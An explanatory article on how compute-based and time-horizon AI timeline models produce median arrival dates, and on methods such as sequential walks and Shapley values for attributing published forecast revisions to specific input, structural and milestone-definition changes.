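# Why Published AI Timeline Medians Moved: Attributing Forecast Revisions to Specific Inputs

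## How a forecasting model turns inputs into a median date

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or have a stated effect on the world. Since nobody knows the date, forecasters spread their probability over many years. Readers tend to remember the median, the date by which the forecaster gives the milestone a 50% chance of having arrived. The forecasts that people in the field argue about most come from quantitative models, whose builders have revised their medians repeatedly since 2020. One median moved from about 2050 to about 2040, others moved several years later, and revisions in 2026 moved medians sharply earlier.

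A forecaster's median might move by ten years because of new data on how fast computing power grows. The forecaster might also have rewritten the model's equations, started forecasting a slightly different event, or given more weight to a hunch that no model contains. The new date alone isn't enough to tell these causes apart. Dividing a revision among them requires some knowledge of how a model calculates a date, and the core of that calculation is short.

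### Where supply meets requirement

Forecasters measure the computation used to train an AI system by counting arithmetic operations, in FLOP (floating-point operations). GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. Compute-based forecasts assume that some larger number, the compute requirement, would be enough to train an AI that reaches the milestone. The forecaster estimates this requirement and how fast the computation available to the largest training run is growing, then finds the date when the available computation reaches the requirement.

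The supply depends on four inputs. Three of them multiply to give the physical computation: the money a developer will put into a single training run, the computation each dollar buys, and the length of the run. Computation per dollar rises as chips improve and get cheaper, and the same chips perform twice as many operations in six months as in three. The fourth input is algorithmic efficiency, which rises when better training methods let developers get the same ability out of fewer operations. Physical computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency is effective compute, the quantity that most of these models track. Tom Davidson, in a 2023 report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, gives the example that one FLOP used with 2025 software may be worth ten used with 2020 software.

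Effective compute therefore needs a base year, and the compute requirement must assume that year's algorithms. A modeller can instead measure supply in raw FLOP and lower the requirement over time as algorithms improve. Davidson treats the two conventions as equivalent, and they are, as long as the modeller doesn't use both at once and count the same progress twice.

Because the components multiply, their growth rates add once they are on a logarithmic scale. The convenient unit is the order of magnitude (OOM), a factor of ten. If effective compute grows at a steady rate, the arrival date follows from one division:

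*arrival date = start date + (log₁₀ compute requirement − log₁₀ current effective compute) ÷ growth in OOMs per year*

Astral Codex Ten says the early forecasts had to cover roughly twelve OOMs and assumed growth of 3.6-fold a year, or 0.56 OOMs. Twelve divided by 0.56 is about 22 years, so a forecaster starting in 2020 would predict arrival in the early 2040s. Data from the research group Epoch, which John Crox used in a 2025 review of Davidson's model, put growth at 10.7-fold a year, or 1.03 OOMs, which shortens the wait to about 12 years. Making the requirement ten times larger delays arrival by 1.8 years at the slower growth rate and by just under one year at the faster rate, so the effect of changing one input depends on the value of another.

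Growth in the models is rarely steady. In a simple calculation without automation, Davidson has the effective compute of the largest training run growing by about 0.7 OOMs a year at first, then by about 0.4 once a developer can no longer increase its share of the world's AI chips. When the rate varies like this, a computer finds the arrival date by stepping forward through time until supply reaches the requirement. Dividing the distance by the average growth rate still works, so a distance of four OOMs at an average of 0.5 OOMs a year takes eight years.

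### Three families of model

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors model forecasts the arrival of transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI with an effect on the world at least as large as the industrial revolution's. She told the interviewer Daniel Filan that she took this to mean an economy that doubles every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five, and that her proxy for TAI's arrival was the date when someone could afford to train a single model capable of this. To estimate how much computation the training would require, she started from the human brain, which her colleague Joe Carlsmith had estimated to perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. She used six "anchors", or ways of getting from biology to a training requirement. The lifetime anchor counts what one brain computes while growing up, about 10²⁴ FLOP over thirty years. At the other extreme, the evolution anchor counts the computation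 in the nervous systems of all our ancestors, back to the first animals with neurons. The genome anchor assumes a model with as many adjustable parameters as the human genome has bytes. The three neural-network anchors start from a model about ten times larger than the brain and extrapolate how much training existing networks of a given size need.

Those three anchors run from about 10³¹ to about 10³⁸ FLOP, and most of that spread comes from the effective horizon length, which is how long a system has to act before it gets a unit of feedback. A language model gets feedback after every word, while a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft may have to finish a ten-minute match first. If each piece of feedback takes a thousand times longer to get, the compute requirement goes up by about three OOMs. The seven OOMs between the lowest and highest neural-network anchors come to more than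 twelve years at the growth rate Cotra assumed, so Astral Codex Ten seems too relaxed when it argues that such differences hardly matter over a distance of twelve OOMs. Her median is steadier than this suggests because, as the same essay explains, she took a weighted average of the anchors, and the extremes roughly cancel. Cotra told Filan that she found the weights the most subjective part of the exercise, but that equal weights gave a similar median. The uncertainty about the requirement still spanned about 22 OOMs.

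Davidson's 2023 model belongs to a family that adds automation feedback. He kept Cotra's distribution of requirements, with artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the milestone, defined as AI able to perform practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. He mainly changed how the supply of effective compute grows. In his model, as effective compute rises, AI systems take over a growing share of the tasks in software research, chip design and the wider economy. Their work speeds up the improvement of algorithms and chips and raises the money available for training, which makes effective compute rise faster still. This feedback does not run away immediately, because each further improvement takes more research than the last and the tasks that AI cannot yet do become bottlenecks. Davidson estimated that AGI would need about four orders of magnitude more effective compute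 than an AI able to perform a fifth of cognitive tasks. With his best-guess inputs, the model crosses that gap in about five years with automation, compared with about 12 years with human effort alone. His median for AGI was 2043, compared with his figure of 2053 for the biological anchors model. The framework does not treat training data separately, and it ignores delays between developing an AI and deploying it.

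More recent models estimate the requirement from the performance of AI systems instead of from biology. They use the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR times human professionals on a set of mostly software tasks, and an AI's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds at a stated rate, such as 50% or 80%. The simplest forecast extends the trend in this measure. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) calculated that, with a doubling every 170 days, AI would complete month-long tasks at 80% reliability in four years. That is between eight and nine doublings, or nearly a 400-fold increase. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) drew on a more elaborate model for *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of AI development. The group's successor to that model, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*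 (December 2025), brings the time horizon back into the compute framework. The forecaster guesses what horizon an AI would need to take over all of a company's coding, and the model extrapolates the effective compute that corresponds to that horizon. It then simulates the growth of effective compute up to that level, including AI's contribution to AI research.

METR can measure time horizons, but a horizon means little without its success rate and type of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026 AI systems would have a 50% horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, but a 90% horizon of only hours or days. The horizon required for full automation of coding is also very uncertain. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and one of the model's builders, asked in the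 December 2025 post whether a month at 80% would be enough or whether it would take a hundred years. The shape of the trend matters just as much. The AI Futures Project prefers a superexponential curve, in which each doubling is easier than the last, arguing that an AI better than humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. When Kokotajlo switched to a plain exponential and kept his other inputs the same, his date for full coding automation moved five years later, to 2034. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged both problems and added two other ways of setting the requirement, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue.

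### From single dates to a median

So far each calculation has used one value per input and produced one date. But forecasters are unsure of nearly every input, so they give each uncertain input a probability distribution and run a Monte Carlo simulation. The simulation draws one value for every input, calculates the resulting arrival date, and repeats this thousands of times with new draws. The model's probability that the milestone arrives by a given year is the share of runs in which it does. The median is the middle date when all the runs are sorted by arrival date, with those that never reach the milestone placed last.

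This median can differ from the median-parameter date, which is the date the model gives when every input is set to its own median. For example, Davidson's best-guess inputs give five years for AI to go from a fifth of cognitive tasks to all of them, while the median of his Monte Carlo runs is about three. Part of the difference arises because the inputs constrain one another. A run that draws a low requirement for AGI leaves no room for a large distance between weaker AI and AGI, so the median distance in the simulation falls from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3. The 10th percentile of the runs is 0.8 years and the 90th is 12.5.

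A simulation reflects only the uncertainty its builder includes. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, objected that Cotra's model was overconfident because it used fixed values for the growth of algorithmic efficiency and the fall in computing prices. Her elaborate distribution for the compute requirement did not account for errors in either value.

Most forecasters then adjust the model's output to allow for its mistakes and omissions, producing an all-things-considered forecast. The adjustment can go in either direction. In January 2026, Eli Lifland, who builds the AI Futures Project's models with Kokotajlo, set his median for full coding automation about a year and a half later than the model's, and his median for AI that matches top experts about a year and a half earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since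 AI 2027* (2026) reports these figures. The group wrote it because newspapers had confused different kinds of date. Several articles had compared the scenario's 2027 with a median-parameter date from the new model, but 2027 was the authors' modal year, the single most likely one. Their medians were already later in April 2025, as expected for a distribution with a long tail of late dates.

### The revisions

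The table below lists the main published revisions, which cover milestones requiring different levels of capability. An Automated Coder (AC) is an AI capable enough that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman Coder (SC) is somewhat more capable. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) can also replace the human researchers. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is what Kokotajlo and Lifland now mean by AGI, equals or beats the best human specialists in nearly every kind of mental work.

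The dates for AC come from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In the latest revision, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) gave a likely year for SAR instead of an exact median and assumed that nobody deliberately slows development by much. They also gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Each row for a named person shows that person's own forecast. The SC row compares median-parameter dates from two models, both using Lifland's inputs.

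| Forecaster or model | Milestone | Old date | New date | When revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | TAI | about 2050 | about 2040 | 2022 |
| Kokotajlo | AGI | 2029 | 2027 | December 2022 |
| Davidson's model, against biological anchors | AGI | 2053 | 2043 | 2023 |
| Lifland | AGI | about 2050 | 2038 | between July 2022 and January 2024 |
| Davidson's model, rerun by Crox | AGI | 2043 | 2030 | 2025 |
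| AI Futures Project's models | SC | January 2027 | December 2031 | December 2025 |
| Kokotajlo | TED-AI | 2028 | December 2030 | between April 2025 and January 2026 |
| Lifland | TED-AI | 2031 | January 2035 | between April 2025 and January 2026 |
| Kokotajlo | AC | late 2029 | mid-2028 | April 2026 |
| Lifland | AC | early 2032 | mid-2030 | April 2026 |
| Kokotajlo | SAR | 50% before 2029 | likely in 2027 | November 2026 |

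## Methods for dividing a change in a median among its inputs

Each row in the table of revisions gives an old date and a new one, but no cause. Forecasters usually explain the difference in words. The AI Futures Project, for example, put the later dates of its December 2025 model down "in significant part" to smaller assumed speedups of AI research before full automation. An attribution replaces such a phrase with a number of years. Take a model F that turns a list of inputs into a date. The change to explain is

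*Δ = F(new inputs) − F(old inputs)*

An attribution assigns every changed input a number of years, positive or negative, so that the numbers add up to Δ.

Dividing a change in a median among its inputs is difficult in compute-based models because the effect of each input depends on the others. These models calculate the wait by dividing the gap between current and required compute by a growth rate. In an invented example, a forecaster puts current effective compute at 10²⁷ FLOP, the requirement at 10³⁶ FLOP and growth at 0.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year, so the gap is nine OOMs and the wait is 18 years. The forecaster then lowers the requirement to 10³³ FLOP and raises growth to 1 OOM a year, which leaves a gap of six OOMs and a wait of 6 years. The revision shortens the wait by 12 years, and an attribution method has to divide those years between the lower requirement and the faster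 growth.

### One input at a time

An obvious approach is to start from the old inputs, replace one of them, note the new date, put the old value back and move on to the next input:

*contribution of input i = F(old inputs, except the new value of i) − F(old inputs)*

Changing only the growth rate means nine OOMs take 9 years, which shortens the forecast by 9 years. Changing only the requirement means six OOMs take 12 years at the old rate, which shortens it by 6. These reductions sum to 15 years, three more than the 12-year revision.

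The excess arises because a lower requirement saves fewer years when growth is fast. Removing three OOMs from the distance saves six years at 0.5 OOMs a year, but only three years at 1 OOM a year. The two separate runs therefore count three of the years twice. This is the interaction, the part of the change that appears only when the forecaster revises both inputs together:

*interaction = F(both new) − F(only growth new) − F(only requirement new) + F(both old)*

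In this example, the interaction term is 6 − 9 − 12 + 18 = 3 years, which lengthens the wait and offsets part of the reductions from changing each input alone.

In finance, the unexplained remainder can be large enough to matter. European insurers must explain each year's investment gains and losses by cause. *Profit and loss attribution* (Flaig and Junike, 2023) tested the usual methods on a US corporate bond held by a European investor, dividing twenty years of gains and losses among interest rates, credit spreads and the exchange rate. Changing one factor at a time left an average of 0.3 to 0.4% of the bond's face value unexplained, and 2.4% in 2020 with quarterly updates.

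The method can also miss a cause entirely. Flaig and Junike describe a European who holds American shares and hedges the currency risk on their starting value. If only the exchange rate moves, the hedge cancels the loss, so the method assigns the exchange rate a contribution of zero. But in 2003 the shares also rose, and the hedge did not cover the gain. The portfolio grew by 22% while the share index grew by 26%, and the exchange rate accounts for the gap. The same could happen in a timelines model. If the old arrival date was 2035, lowering the assumed growth of chip production in the 2040s does not change the date by itself, but it starts to matter once a higher requirement has pushed arrival past 2040.

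Labour economists often report the interaction as a separate item. The Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition divides a gap in average pay between two groups into a part due to characteristics, such as education, and a part due to how much pay each characteristic brings. Jann (2008), in *The Blinder–Oaxaca decomposition for linear regression models*, sets out a threefold version. With X for average characteristics, β for the pay that each one brings, and A and B for the groups, it reads

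*gap = (X_A − X_B)β_B + X_B(β_A − β_B) + (X_A − X_B)(β_A − β_B)*

where the last term is the interaction. A forecaster who followed this practice would report 9 years saved by growth, 6 by the requirement and 3 lost to interaction. Those figures hold only from the viewpoint of the old forecast, however. Starting from the new one, restoring the old growth rate costs 6 years and restoring the old requirement costs 3, which falls three years short of 12. Jann's reverse formula has the same feature: the interaction changes sign when the analyst starts from the other group.

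### Changing the inputs in sequence

The leftover disappears if the modeller keeps each new value in place before changing the next:

*contribution of the jth input = F(first j inputs new) − F(first j − 1 inputs new)*

Each intermediate date appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the contributions must sum to Δ. If the forecaster changes the requirement first, the wait goes from 18 years to 12 and then to 6, so each input saves 6 years. If the forecaster changes growth first, the wait goes from 18 years to 9 and then to 6, so growth saves 9 years and the requirement saves 3. Growth therefore looks as important as the requirement in the first order and three times as important in the second, because the contribution of whichever input is changed last includes the whole interaction.

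Bank analysts call such a sequence a walk. Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites*, use a toy sales forecast to show that the order of the steps can change which cause looks larger. Their model predicts 16 sales at $2 each, but the true figures are 10 sales at $1 each, so it overestimates revenue by $22. Correcting the price first assigns $16 of the error to price and $6 to volume, while correcting the volume first assigns $10 to price and $12 to volume.

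The order in which a forecaster published changes can sometimes justify the order used to divide up the revision. If the forecaster published a new growth rate one year and a new requirement the next, the median with only the first change was a real forecast. When all the changes appear at once, as in a new version of a model, the publication history doesn't justify any particular order.

### The Shapley value

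The usual way to avoid choosing an order is to calculate every order and take the average. The result is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a group among its members. With k changed inputs there are k! orders, and the contribution of input i is

*φᵢ = (1/k!) × the sum, over all orders, of the change in F when i switches to its new value*

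The same quantity has a form that needs fewer runs of the model. Let S be any set of the other inputs that already have their new values, and |S| the number of inputs in it:

*φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (k − |S| − 1)! / k! ] × [ F(S and i new) − F(S new) ]*

In the worked example, growth shortens the timeline by 9 years in one order and 6 in the other, an average of 7.5. The requirement shortens it by 3 and 6 years in those same orders, an average of 4.5. The two averages add up to the full 12 years, with the three-year interaction split equally between the inputs.

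*Decomposition procedures for distributional analysis* (Shorrocks, 2013) adapted this method to the study of inequality, and economists now use it on models of saving, wages and wealth. *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* (Audoly, McGee and colleagues, 2025) makes the case for it. It is the only rule with four properties: the contributions add up exactly to the total change, they do not depend on the order in which the inputs are changed, an input that never affects the result gets zero, and an input's contribution to a sum of several quantities equals the sum of its contributions to each.

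An equal split of the interaction is a convention for sharing years that neither input saved alone, not a fact about AI progress, and averaging the two orders can hide a disagreement between them. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues, 2026) found such disagreements in hospital records. Among intensive-care patients with a moderately raised heart rate, men died more often than women. With women as the reference group, differences in the patients' condition on admission raised men's mortality by 2.1 percentage points. With men as the reference, the same differences lowered it by 0.7 points, although that figure was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The paper repeated the comparison on 139 subsets of the records. With the most complex of its five statistical models, at least one component changed sign in 76 subsets, and the reversal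 was significant at the 5% level in 19 of those. The paper recommends always reporting both directions, because an average of two opposite signs hides the reversal. The worked example can easily follow that advice by reporting that growth saved 6 to 9 years (midpoint 7.5) and the requirement saved 3 to 6 (midpoint 4.5).

The result also depends on how the modeller groups the inputs. Suppose the growth rate rose because algorithms and spending each added 0.25 OOMs a year, and the modeller treats them as separate inputs. The Shapley value then assigns 3.83 years to each of them and 4.33 to the requirement. The requirement's share has fallen by two months only because growth now counts as two inputs. The Owen value prevents this by averaging only over the orders that keep the members of a group together. It leaves the requirement at 4.5 years and splits the 7.5 years for growth equally, giving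 algorithms and spending 3.75 each. Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, advise analysts to fix the groups before looking at any results, so that they can't choose the groups that give the answer they prefer.

Other rules also avoid an arbitrary order. One applies when the result is a product or a ratio, which logarithms turn into a sum. The wait in the example fell by a factor of 3, of which growth contributed a factor of 2 and the requirement a factor of 1.5. Dividing the 12 years in proportion to the logarithms of these factors gives 7.6 years to growth and 4.4 to the requirement. Another rule moves all the inputs from old to new together in tiny steps and adds up each one's effect, which gives 7.8 and 4.2. It requires inputs that can change smoothly, so it does not work when a modeller has replaced an equation.

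| Method | Years saved by growth | Years saved by requirement | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time, from the old forecast | 9 | 6 | −3 |
| One at a time, from the new forecast | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| In sequence, requirement first | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| In sequence, growth first | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 7.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Logarithms | 7.6 | 4.4 | 0 |
| Tiny steps along a straight line | 7.8 | 4.2 | 0 |

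The three order-free rules agree to within four months here, so choosing among them matters much less than avoiding a single arbitrary order. The Shapley value is also practical to compute for a handful of inputs. If the old and new dates are already available, it takes 2ᵏ − 2 further runs for k inputs, which is 2 for two inputs, 30 for five and 1,022 for ten. For more inputs, Mei and Lin suggest averaging over a random sample of orders, and the resulting shares still sum exactly to the total change.

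### Medians and the passage of time

The worked example has one value per input, so it divides a change in a median-parameter date. The median of a full distribution does not always move with that date. In another invented example, a model splits the wait into two independent stages, each equally likely to take 2, 4 or 12 years. The median-parameter wait is 4 + 4 = 8 years, but the nine equally likely totals are 4, 6, 6, 8, 14, 14, 16, 16 and 24 years, so the median is 14. Raising the middle value of one stage from 4 years to 5 increases the median-parameter wait to 9 but leaves the median at 14. Lowering the slowest value of both stages from 12 years to 6 leaves the median-parameter wait at 8 but reduces the median from 14 to 8. An attribution based on median-parameter dates would therefore assign zero years to the second change, even though it reduced the median by six years.

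To avoid this, the modeller has to replace each input's distribution as a whole and rerun the simulation for every combination of old and new distributions. In the banking models in Mei and Lin's work on component models, an analyst can instead divide the loss within each simulated path and then average the shares, because the bank's forecast is itself an average over the paths. This shortcut doesn't work for a median, which isn't an average. Reusing the same random draws in every simulation also helps keep random variation from being mistaken for the effect of an input.

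A median can also move when no input has changed at all. Suppose a milestone has the same chance of arriving every year, about 3.4%, which makes the median wait 20 years. Two years pass without arrival and the forecaster learns nothing else. The chance for each coming year is still 3.4% and the median wait is still 20 years, so the median date is now two years later. In general, if S(t) is the original probability that the milestone has not arrived after t years, then after s uneventful years the new median is the year m that satisfies

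*S(m) = S(s) ÷ 2*

The size of the drift depends on the shape of the distribution. If arrival is equally likely at any time in the next 40 years, the median is again 20 years away, but two years without arrival move it only one year later, to year 21. If S(t) is 20 ÷ (20 + t), the yearly chance of arrival starts just under 5% and declines. The median also starts at year 20, but two years without arrival move it four years later, to year 24.

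A median-parameter date need not drift as time passes. In the worked example, two years of growth at 0.5 OOMs a year would raise effective compute to 10²⁸ FLOP and cut the wait from 18 years to 16, so the date would stay the same. When forecasts come from different years, a modeller should therefore compare dates rather than waits, and list the drift of a median separately. To calculate this drift, the modeller reruns the old model with the old inputs and discards every run in which the milestone should already have arrived. Omitting the drift can make new evidence look weaker than it was. Cotra's median moved about ten years earlier over two years in which TAI did not arrive, so her reasons for the change also had to outweigh any drift toward later dates.

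### How official forecasters account for revisions

The trustees of the US Social Security system already separate the effect of passing time from other changes in their forecasts. They project the system's finances over 75 years, and each annual report drops one year from the start of that period and adds one at the end. In the *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026), the projected deficit rose from 3.82% of taxable payroll to 4.42%. The change of period alone added 0.07 percentage points. New demographic data and assumptions added 0.44 points, mostly because the trustees lowered the long-run birth rate from 1.90 children per woman to 1.75. Legislation added 0.16 points, a better economic outlook removed 0.10, and new disability assumptions removed 0.02. The remaining 0.05 points came from an item combining new methods, updated programme data and interactions. The items sum to the total, but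 readers can't see how large the interactions were.

Even when a breakdown adds up exactly to the total change, the size of each part depends on how the categories are defined. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes budget projections for the US Congress, raised its projected deficits for 2026–2035 by $1.4 trillion between January 2025 and February 2026. The Peter G. Peterson Foundation's *National Debt Outlook Gets Worse as Interest Costs Exceed $1 Trillion Annually* gives the official breakdown, in which legislative changes added $3.4 trillion, economic changes added $0.7 trillion and technical changes removed $2.7 trillion. Most of the technical reduction was revenue from new tariffs, which many readers would call a policy change. In its own summary, CBO (2026) instead groups the causes by policy and reports that tariffs reduced deficits by $3.0 trillion, including their effects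 on the economy and interest payments.

The most detailed accounts of this kind come from nowcasting, the estimation of current economic growth before the official figures exist. The New York Fed's *Nowcasting Report* (2019) lists every data release of the preceding weeks with the value its model expected, the actual value and a weight. The impact of a release on the estimate is

*impact = weight × (actual value − expected value)*

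In the first week of April 2019, the New York Fed's estimate of second-quarter GDP growth rose from 1.62% to 1.95%. Most of the rise came from one survey of manufacturing employment. The model's forecast for the survey index was 53.3 and the actual reading was 57.5. Multiplied by a weight of 0.051, that difference added 0.21 percentage points to the estimate. Revisions to older data and changes in the model's parameters are listed separately. For a later version of the model, Almuzara, Baker and colleagues found in *The New York Fed Staff Nowcast 2.0* (2023) that parameter revisions, including adjustments for outliers, caused 6.8% of all movement in the estimates in 2014–2016 and 19.0% in 2021–2022.

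The New York Fed's formula revises a forecast only when new data differ from what was predicted. AI forecasters could apply the same rule by writing down what they expect of the next models. A new system that matches the projected trend is no reason to move a median, however impressive it looks.

CBO also publishes sensitivity analyses, which estimate what would happen if an input changed, whereas an attribution explains a revision that a forecaster has already made. *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget* calculates how much larger deficits would be if the economy did worse than CBO forecasts in one of four ways. Each scenario taken alone would add between $166 billion and $379 billion over ten years. An input can have a large effect in a sensitivity analysis but account for none of a revision if the forecaster did not change it. For example, Kokotajlo switched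 to a plain exponential trend to test his forecast, and that switch explains none of the difference between his published medians.

Multiplying a sensitivity by the size of a change can also mislead. In the worked example, very small increases from the old growth rate shorten the wait at a rate of 36 years per additional OOM a year. Growth rose by 0.5 OOM a year, so multiplying gives a saving of 18 years, which would eliminate the wait. The rise in growth alone actually saved 9 years.

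### What a modeller must publish

Outsiders cannot repeat an attribution from the old and new dates alone. Waits of 18 and 6 years do not show how much of the 12-year change came from growth and how much from the requirement. Outsiders need to run the model on mixtures of old and new inputs, which takes working code for both versions and all the inputs for each, including those that stayed the same. For a probabilistic model, they also need the distributions, any correlations between inputs, and the random seeds. The New York Fed shared its code and a year of data but could not share a few proprietary series, so outsiders could not exactly reproduce its published estimates.

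Some mixtures of old and new equations and inputs make no sense. If a new version of a model requires an input that the old version lacks, nobody can run the old equations on the new inputs. In their paper on forecast runs, Mei and Lin recommend treating changes that depend on each other like this as a single input. The modeller is best placed to identify those changes, and publishing a list would save outsiders from guessing.

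The modeller also has to state the exact milestone, the day on which each forecast was current, and whether the published date is a median or a median-parameter date. For an all-things-considered forecast, the modeller also has to state how much the forecaster adjusted the model's output before and after the revision. If the forecaster publishes only the adjusted date, even an outsider who reruns the model perfectly can mistake a change in the forecaster's judgement for the effect of growth or the requirement. Banks face the same problem when managers override a model's projected losses, and Mei and Lin count those overrides among the inputs.

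## New value, new model or new target: three kinds of revision

Before dividing a revision among inputs, a modeller has to find out whether the forecaster changed a number in the model, the model's equations, or the event the date refers to.

A parameter change gives an input a new value without changing the model's equations. Anyone with the old model's code can test for one by running it with the forecaster's new value and checking whether it produces the new date. In April 2026, for example, Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened their estimates of how long AI time horizons take to double from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months respectively, according to the AI Futures Project.

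The test must use the value the forecaster adopted, because someone free to choose which input to adjust could produce almost any date. In the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a forum version of the December 2025 announcement, one of the developers experimented with the website's starting settings. Making the time-horizon trend almost exponential moved the forecast date for the Automated Coder (AC) to January 2040. Lengthening the present doubling time to 9.5 months instead moved it to December 2039, so an outsider who saw only the date could not have known which input had changed.

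A structural change replaces an equation or adds a cause missing from the old model, so the forecaster's new assumption has no counterpart among the old inputs. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project's model applied each software improvement immediately. The project then added the training run that a company needs before it can benefit from a better algorithm, which slowed projected progress after full coding automation. In the same update, Lifland raised from 2.1 to 2.3 a parameter for how quickly AI systems get better at choosing and interpreting experiments, which speeds up projected progress over the same period.

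A milestone redefinition changes the event being forecast. The old model can produce the new date with the same equations and values if it is used to forecast a different event. Cotra's 2022 revision was partly of this kind, because she also loosened her definition of "transformative". A modeller should subtract the years a redefinition adds or removes before attributing the rest of the revision, since those years don't reflect a changed view of AI progress.

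### Dates that move without a change of mind

A published date can also move because someone switches from one statistic to another. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 5% in each of the next eleven years. The mode is 2027, but the median is the end of 2030, when the cumulative probability reaches 50%. A newspaper that quoted the mode one year and the median the next would report a delay of about three years, even though the forecast hadn't changed.

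When the group started drafting *AI 2027* in January 2024, Kokotajlo's median year for AGI was 2027. By the time the scenario came out in April 2025, his median had moved to 2028. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained at the time that the scenario stayed centred on 2027 because that was still his modal year, and because changing it would have been annoying. The one-year revision was easy to miss because the year in the title stayed the same but now represented his mode instead of his median.

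The opposite error followed in January 2026, when newspapers covered the group's new model. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* correctly described 2027 as the year the group had thought most likely for automated coding. It then contrasted 2027 with "the 2030s" and gave 2034 as the revised prediction for superintelligence. The article also quoted Kokotajlo's remark that the group's timelines were already longer than 2027 at publication, and this should have ruled out the comparison.

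The Guardian, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror made the same comparison of a mode with a median-parameter date, according to the AI Futures Project's correction. They also presented the website's default results, which used Lifland's inputs, as Kokotajlo's view. The group accepted that it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently, although Kokotajlo and colleagues had added a note about the mode to the scenario's foreword in November 2025. In a comment on the correction, the group said it had contacted every publication. Only one replied, and it denied making an error.

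A like-for-like comparison uses each person's old and new medians for the same milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's moved from 2031 to January 2035. Lifland treats a bare year as the middle of that year, so the delays are about 2.5 and 3.5 years. Measuring from the scenario's modal year instead would wrongly give delays of about 3.5 and 7.5 years.

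A forecast can also move because the forecaster has changed what it is conditional on. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project decided that its dates would from then on assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it, for example. If a deliberate slowdown has probability *p* and would delay the milestone beyond date *t*, then

*P(arrival by t) = (1 − p) × P(arrival by t, given no slowdown)*

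Brendan Halstead, who also works on the model, gave AC a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 on the new assumption. Someone who agreed with him but put the chance of such a slowdown at 25% would have an unconditional probability of 45%. The conditional median is therefore before January 2030 and the unconditional median is after it, even though both reflect the same view of the technology.

The group's earlier forecasts are hard to convert. Its supplementary materials had implied that the dates allowed for non-technical slowdowns, but the group admitted that it had not thought much about this and that some forecasters had assumed the opposite. The new condition would have moved the median earlier for any forecaster who had allowed for a slowdown and changed nothing for those who hadn't. The group's August medians were slightly earlier than its April ones, but the record doesn't show whether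 the new condition contributed.

### Similar names, different milestones

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project set out demanding definitions for the milestones in its forecasts. It defined each one by imagining the AI placed in the present day, except for the older Superhuman Coder (SC), which it defined by comparison with an enhanced human staff.

| Milestone | What the AI must be able to do |
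|---|---|
| AC | Match the output of a leading AI company's human coders working without AI, using 5% of the company's computing power |
| SC | Match those coders if each were as good as the best of them, worked 30 times faster and had 30 copies |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Choose and interpret experiments as well as a staff made up entirely of top researchers, using 1% of the company's computing power, and also qualify as an AC |
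| TED-AI | Automate 95% of remote jobs in the US, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare |

The group describes SC as only somewhat stronger than AC, though their definitions imply very different output. If speed and numbers simply multiplied, SC's thirty copies per staff coder, each working thirty times faster, would do the work of 900 coders. The description makes sense if SC would arrive shortly after AC, since a company whose AI can do all of its coding could soon run many fast copies.

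In December 2025 the group changed its headline milestone from SC to AC, which is easier, so its old and new headline forecasts are not directly comparable. Lifland's median for SC was 2030 in April 2025, and his median for AC was 2032 after the new model came out. The two-year difference understates how much later his forecast became, because SC would arrive later than AC.

A modeller could isolate the effect of the redefinition by running one model with one set of inputs and reading off both dates. The published figures nearly allow this comparison. With Lifland's inputs, the new model gave a median of late 2030 for AC, and a date of December 2031 for SC when each parameter was set to its median. But the gap of about a year reflects both the change of milestone and the change of statistic.

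A milestone can be reworded without being changed. By April 2026 the group was defining AC by whether a company would rather lose its software engineers than its AI. The December definition was worded differently but involved the same choice between a company with only AI coders and one with only human coders. Under both definitions, a company with an AC might still gain by keeping some of its engineers, so "full automation of coding" is a slightly misleading description.

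The definition of SAR changed in December 2025 but the name did not, so readers could miss the change. At the time of *AI 2027*, a SAR had to match a company's best researchers sped up 30-fold and 30 times as numerous. Now it only has to match the best researchers at their normal speed and in their normal numbers. The new definition would bring the forecast date forward even if nothing else in the model changed.

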